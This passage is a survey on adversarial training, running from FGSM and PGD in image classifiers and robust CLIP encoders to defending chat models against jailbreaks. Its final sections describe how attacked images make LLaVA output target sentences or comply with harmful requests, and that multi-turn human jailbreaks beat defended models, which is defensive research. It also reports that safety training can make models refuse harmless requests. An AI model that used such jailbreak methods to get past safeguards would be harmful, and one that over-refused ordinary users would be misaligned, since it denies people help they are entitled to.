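| LIET | 49.99% | 43 min | 19.88% | 3.2 h |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 min | 19.55% | 3.1 h |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 min | 17.87% | 10.0 h |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 min | 18.79% | 2.3 h |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 32 min | 16.33% | 2.3 h |
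| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 min | 14.87% | 2.3 h |

N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the gradient step and does not clip the result. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, so on TinyImageNet it needs about four times as much GPU memory as plain FGSM. LIET removes label information during training. Pan and Yao developed LIET themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

The best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of PGD's robust accuracy in less than half the training time. There is now little reason to use GradAlign, which was slower and less robust than PGD on TinyImageNet. Stability still varies among one-step methods. The robust accuracy of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three CIFAR-10 runs. NuAT reached 50.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD reached 26.90%.

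Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The running average of the weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed about 70% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimising that loss does little to move the weights back.

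To prevent collapse, Pan replaces the weights with their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than a set amount. Combined with a new training loss, this prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with roughly half the computation. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

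### FGSM in fine-tuning

Someone who starts from a robust checkpoint may not need these remedies. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a robust Swin transformer and a robust ViT on five datasets, using either PGD-7 or the simplest form of FGSM, which takes one full step from the unaltered image. In each run they trained all the weights, the head, the biases or adapters. FGSM did not collapse in any of these runs at 4/255 or 8/255, although it often does at 8/255 when training starts from random weights.

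For the Swin transformer, FGSM lowered robust accuracy under PGD-10 by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and raised clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. Fine-tuning took about a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average run took 195 minutes instead of 792. The ViT lost somewhat more robust accuracy at 8/255, 1.85 points.

AutoAttack gave similar results on two of the datasets, Stanford Dogs and Flowers-102. The average difference between PGD and FGSM training was between 0.1 and 0.5 points on 1,000 test images per dataset. The robustness of the FGSM-trained networks to PGD attacks was evidently not just a result of gradient masking.

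Adding a random start or GradAlign did not help. On Caltech256 at 8/255, average robust accuracy was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign. GradAlign also took 51% longer.

FGSM also suits RoLI because RoLI computes attacks in two stages, first to train the head and then to train the whole network. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using FGSM in both stages gave 35.34% robust accuracy in 3 hours, compared with 36.56% in 12.5 hours with PGD in both. Using FGSM for the head and PGD for the whole network gave the highest robust accuracy, 37.35%, in 7.8 hours.

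### Where FGSM fine-tuning breaks down

Zhao and Bagchi raised the perturbation budget on Caltech256 until the Swin transformer failed. Each cell shows two robust accuracies under PGD-10, the first after PGD fine-tuning and the second after FGSM fine-tuning. The budget is the same in training and testing.

| Budget | All weights | Adapters | Biases | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.5% / 63.6% | 74.8% / 74.5% | 73.0% / 72.9% | 71.4% / 71.3% |
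| 12/255 | 40.9% / 37.7% | 46.1% / 41.5% | 45.0% / 39.4% | not reported |
| 16/255 | 34.5% / 24.5% | 37.1% / 26.9% | 35.4% / 24.1% | 31.1% / 27.2% |
| 24/255 | 2.9% / 9.1% | 25.7% / 5.9% | 23.7% / 9.1% | 17.8% / 11.9% |

Catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255 with full fine-tuning, at 16/255 with adapters and at 24/255 with bias tuning. Linear probing never collapsed, even at 32/255. The table reports the best epoch of each run, so it understates the failures. At 12/255, full fine-tuning with FGSM looks only three points worse than with PGD, but a user who kept the last checkpoint could get a much worse result.

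Even without a collapse, training with FGSM gives lower robust accuracy than training with PGD at large budgets, because FGSM is a weaker attack. At 32/255, linear probing reached 5.0% robust accuracy with FGSM and 10.9% with PGD.

Zhao and Bagchi attribute the stability to the robust starting weights, and suggest that training fewer weights helps further by limiting how much the features can change. This fits the earlier findings on curvature. A frozen robust backbone cannot develop a noise-amplifying filter, and adversarial pretraining should leave the loss fairly smooth around each image. But Zhao and Bagchi did not track gradient alignment during fine-tuning, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The model they trained from random weights for comparison was a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer, so the comparison changed the architecture as well as the starting weights.

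Both of their checkpoints were transformers trained on ImageNet at 4/255. It is still unknown whether FGSM is as stable with convolutional networks, LoRA or checkpoints trained at other perturbation budgets. Standard checkpoints are a larger gap in the evidence, because they lack the smooth loss that probably keeps FGSM stable on robust ones. Ngnawé and colleagues showed that adversarial fine-tuning from a standard checkpoint can fail even with PGD unless the budget rises gradually, and nobody seems to have tested FGSM with that schedule.

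When training with FGSM, the usual validation check after each epoch should use at least ten PGD steps, because a weaker attack can miss a collapse in robustness. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network.

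## Vision-language encoders and language models

Adversarial fine-tuning for an ordinary classification task needs labelled images and a new head each time, but CLIP can classify images without either. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned images so that an image's features point in nearly the same direction as its caption's. To turn CLIP into a classifier, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a ship", and the text encoder converts each sentence into features. CLIP then assigns each image to the class whose features have the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on the task.

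Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested the original CLIP on 13 datasets and found that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reduced its average accuracy from 73.1% to 0.0%. Adversarial fine-tuning can make the image encoder more robust, but the robustness must extend to classes missing from the fine-tuning data, and the encoder must keep the broad knowledge that makes it useful.

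### TeCoA

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled images, usually from ImageNet. For an image x with label y, the loss is

max over z of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), tₖ)) ), with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z is the altered image, φ is the image encoder and tₖ is the text feature vector for class k. This is standard adversarial training with the text features as a fixed classification head. The attack weakens the match between the image and the correct sentence relative to the other sentences, and the weight update strengthens it again.

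Mao and colleagues report that robust accuracy improved by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. They trained for ten epochs against a weak attack, with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from TeCoA with ten steps, two epochs and a different optimiser.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with the loss. It uses only the sentences for the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the features of everything else. It also depends only on the direction of the image features, not their length. For example, changing a feature vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves every cosine the same, but a larger model that takes the features directly as input would receive different values and might no longer process them correctly.

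### FARE

Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss is

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen. The attack pushes the features of the altered image as far as it can from the original encoder's features of the clean image, and training pulls them back. The attacker is also free to leave the image unaltered, so a low loss means that the features of clean images have barely changed either.

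Keeping image features close to their original values also limits the change in zero-shot predictions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any sentence changes by at most twice the distance the features have moved, divided by the length of the longer feature vector. If features of length 10 move by 0.5 without changing length, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The bound holds for every sentence, including sentences describing classes outside ImageNet, though a change of 0.1 could still alter which of two similar classes is predicted.

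FARE directly reduces a quantity close to the one Nern and colleagues measured, which is how far an attack can move a backbone's features. Their theory therefore helps explain why robustness from FARE should carry over to new tasks.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's large vision transformer for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the 13 other datasets. The attacks are two versions of APGD with 100 steps each.

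| Encoder | Budget in training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Unseen, clean | Unseen, 2/255 | Unseen, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

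FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the unseen datasets, but TeCoA is better on ImageNet, whose labels were used to train it.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from one dataset, PCAM, where the task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour. FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM under attack and 50.0% on clean images, no better than always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, both encoders trained at 4/255 average about 31%, so FARE's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy.

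Robust accuracy also varies widely between the datasets behind these averages. With a budget of 4/255 in both training and testing, FARE reaches 74.4% robust accuracy on STL-10, a set of ten common kinds of object, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft types. A user with a specialised task should test the encoder on that task before relying on its average accuracy.

### AdvFLYP

TeCoA matches every picture of a dog to the same sentence, whereas CLIP originally learned to match each image to its own caption. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this change of task and data damages the encoder. Their method, AdvFLYP, returns to the original task and uses one million captioned web images from the public LAION-400M collection, slightly fewer images than ImageNet contains.

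For a batch of N pairs, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a constant. The loss is

−(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how well the encoder matches each image to its caption, and the second how well it matches each caption to its image. Each image is also a wrong answer for the other captions in the batch, so the attack alters all the images jointly. It takes two PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The update then changes the image encoder while the text encoder stays frozen.

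A regularised version adds two penalties, one computed from the probabilities of matching each caption and the other from the features. Each compares the encoder's output on attacked images with the original CLIP's output on the same images and with the encoder's own output on clean images.

Xing and colleagues used ViT-B/32, a smaller encoder than the one Schlarmann and colleagues used, and retrained the earlier methods for comparison. Two of these methods are versions of TeCoA. PMG-AFT adds a penalty when its predictions move away from the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR uses the text features to direct the encoder's attention. All figures are averages over 14 datasets at 1/255.

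| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Average of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 3.06% | 0.05% | 2.35% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% | 22.08% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% | 33.00% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% | 34.87% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% | 25.41% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% | 35.61% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% | 38.39% |

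The third attack in the average is a ten-step attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss. TGA-ZSR has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. It scores higher than plain AdvFLYP under PGD-10 but has almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack, so its gradients probably give PGD poor attack directions. AdvFLYP's scores fall by only about a point under AutoAttack, and both versions still score highest.

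A budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, the regularised encoder's accuracy drops from 37.74% at 1/255 to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255. AdvFLYP improves on other methods at small budgets, but these encoders offer almost no protection at the budgets common in the rest of the field.

The small budget may also explain why FARE does so badly here. In Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments, FARE matched TeCoA at 4/255 when both trained with that budget, but was 6.5 points behind when both trained at 2/255. FARE may need stronger attacks in training than TeCoA does.

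Both the web data and the matching task seem to contribute to AdvFLYP's results. When Xing and colleagues used another model to caption ImageNet images and fine-tuned on the resulting pairs, robustness improved over earlier methods, but by less than with web images. The benefit of web data is modest on pictures similar to ImageNet's. On four datasets with ImageNet-like classes in other styles or settings, regularised AdvFLYP averaged 20.64% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 19.66% for PMG-AFT. On ImageNet itself, which PMG-AFT was trained on, AdvFLYP was eight points behind.

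The penalty that compares probabilities raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy, while the penalty that compares features raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes setting a separate limit on feature changes for each image, based on how the text encoder responds.

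### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo answer questions about images by combining CLIP's image encoder with a language model. In LLaVA, a small connecting network converts the image features into vectors that the language model can process like words. Both models keep the CLIP encoder frozen during training, so the remaining parts learn to work with its exact features.

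A user can therefore replace the original encoder's weights with FARE's and change nothing else. This works to the extent that FARE gives clean images nearly the same features as the original encoder does. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE in LLaVA, attacking 500 images per dataset. COCO is a captioning task scored by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those written by people and can exceed 100. VQAv2 consists of questions about images and is scored by accuracy.

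| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE preserves more of LLaVA's normal performance than TeCoA does, as expected from its training loss. But even with the best encoder, attacks cut LLaVA's caption score by more than half, so replacing the encoder only partly protects against an attacker who wants to make the answers worse.

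The swap works much better against attempts to force LLaVA to output one exact sentence, such as a false medical claim. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps. The attack always succeeded against the original encoder, at both 2/255 and 4/255, and never succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. Such a test needs many steps, because the attack was much less successful with only 500.

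An altered image can also make a model comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 such requests when using the original encoder and 13 when using FARE. With an attack at 16/255, these numbers rose to 24 and 15. FARE thus prevented most of the additional compliance caused by this attack, but it did not reduce compliance without an attack. At 64/255, the attack succeeded on 23 requests even with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

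Robust encoders also make LLaVA less reliable on ordinary images. On a test of whether it reports objects that are not there, its score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

### Larger robust encoders

Training an encoder adversarially from the start avoids the need to stay close to the original CLIP's features. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP, a larger vision transformer, this way on a dataset of about a billion captioned web images. They first used two-step PGD on some 5 billion small images, counting repeats, then three and four steps on fewer, larger images. The perturbation budget was 4/255 at first and 8/255 in the last stage. Training took about a week on a cluster of Google TPU v4 processors.

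The following averages are calculated from the results that Wang, Xie and colleagues give for each of nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet, including datasets of cars, flowers and satellite images.

| Encoder | Clean | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP is as accurate as the original CLIP on clean images and more than twice as robust as either fine-tuned encoder. Its robust accuracy on cars is 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE, but on the satellite images it is only 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

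ΔCLIP is also larger than the other encoders, processes larger images and was trained on different data, so adversarial pretraining may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a short fine-tuning run on ImageNet leaves an encoder much less robust than it could be, especially on images that ImageNet does not cover well.

These encoders' features differ from CLIP's, so they cannot directly replace CLIP in an existing LLaVA. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) trained LLaVA around two robust ImageNet classifiers with 632 million and 1 billion weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained LLaVA around ΔCLIP. That LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 120.1 on clean images and 100.1 under attack at 4/255, while LLaVA with FARE scored 106.8 and 52.8 in the same tests.

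Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of pretraining from that of size. One of their encoders had the same architecture as the original CLIP but was adversarially pretrained on web images and captions. Under a strong attack at 8/255, LLaVA with this encoder had an average caption score of 41.6 and 25.9% accuracy on questions, compared with 13.0 and 14.2% with FARE. Without an attack, its caption score was 96.1, close to the 100.3 with the original CLIP.

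A smaller encoder, adversarially trained only on ImageNet, had never learned to connect images with language and scored only 7.3 when captioning attacked images and 54.3 on clean ones. Malik and colleagues propose a quick check for this problem before training the full model. They fit a single matrix that maps the robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then measure zero-shot accuracy under attack. Encoders that did well on this check also did well inside LLaVA.

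The language part of the model can also be trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues used three-step PGD at 4/255 in LLaVA's final training stage. Under the strong attack, this raised the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, while clean performance fell slightly. When they also trained the image encoder, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated the encoder too, but at a twentieth of the base learning rate, and still gained 11.3 points on VQAv2 at 8/255. A low learning rate may keep the encoder's robust features intact.

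Adversarial training of LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder failed for both teams. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model scored zero under the strong attack. Image classifiers can fail similarly when adversarial training starts from a standard checkpoint and uses a fixed perturbation budget. Ngnawé and colleagues prevented many of those failures by raising the budget gradually, which could be worth trying with LLaVA.

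*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on unusual but natural images in classification, segmentation and question answering. It found that versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes did worse than the original in most cases.

### Attacks on text

PGD works on images because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't take a small step from "ship" along the gradient and arrive at another token. The attacker has to search for replacement characters or words instead, often by running the model many times.

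Such searches often succeed against published models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested 20 text classifiers from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Six kinds of attack succeeded 52.70% of the time on average. Fine-tuning made models of the common BERT type more vulnerable, raising attack success by an average of 12.60%, but made a related type, Electra, less vulnerable. Of the altered texts that fooled an original model, 71.3% also fooled the version fine-tuned from it. The study covered only ten pairs or chains of models, but it shows that building on a public backbone that attackers can also use is a risk for text as well as images.

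CLIP's text encoder has the same weakness. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adversarially fine-tunes it with a method called LEAF. The paper reports higher zero-shot accuracy under text attacks, without losing the robustness provided by a robust image encoder. The new text encoder also improved image generation and image search when the text was attacked.

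### Adversarial training on a language model's internal vectors

Attacks on chat models are usually jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. A developer can include such prompts in safety training, but searching for new ones at every training update is extremely slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoid the search by attacking the model's internal vectors.

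A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work on them as they do on pixels. For each harmful request in the training set, the attack alters the embeddings to make a harmful answer more likely. The trainer then updates the weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

−log p(safe answer | altered request) + log p(harmful answer | altered request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

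The first two parts of the loss train the model to refuse despite the attack, and the third preserves its usefulness. The second part can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so it needs a cutoff to keep it from dominating training. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a version based on preference training, which compares a safe answer with a harmful one and needs no separate set of ordinary requests.

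The budget limits how far each token's embedding can move, and is set as a fraction of the typical length of the model's embeddings. This is harder to justify than a pixel budget, because people can't look at an altered embedding and judge whether the request still means the same thing. Altered embeddings also rarely match any real token, so a user could not type them. The training is useful only if robustness to altered embeddings carries over to real prompts.

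Xhonneux and colleagues found that training five language models, with 2 to 7 billion weights, on embedding attacks made three kinds of jailbreak much less successful, although none of them had appeared in training. The method needed far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real token sequences during training.

Adversarial training may make a model less useful, mainly by teaching it to refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that standard knowledge tests can miss this, since a model can still answer multiple-choice questions well while refusing ordinary users. A fair test therefore has to measure both knowledge and refusals of harmless requests in normal conversation.

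Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the features in a model's later layers. Casper and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a defence against failures developers have not foreseen, because changing these features might trigger harmful behaviour even when nobody knows a prompt that triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used attacks designed to elicit specific harmful answers. They report better resistance to jailbreaks than R2D2 with orders of magnitude less computation, and little loss of general ability.

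*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested several defended models, including one with latent adversarial training, against people who tried to jailbreak them over the course of a conversation. These people succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, while the reported success rates for automated single-prompt attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The attacks used in training had altered only single requests, so they did little to prepare the model for a person who changes approach after each refusal.

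*MixAT* (2025) counted a request as broken if any one of several attacks succeeded, a stricter measure similar to AutoAttack's. Earlier defences failed on more than half of the requests by this measure. Training on a mix of real adversarial prompts and embedding attacks reduced this to less than 20%, using about as much compute as training on embedding attacks alone. Embedding attacks take little compute, but they seem to work better when added to real prompts than when used in place of them.
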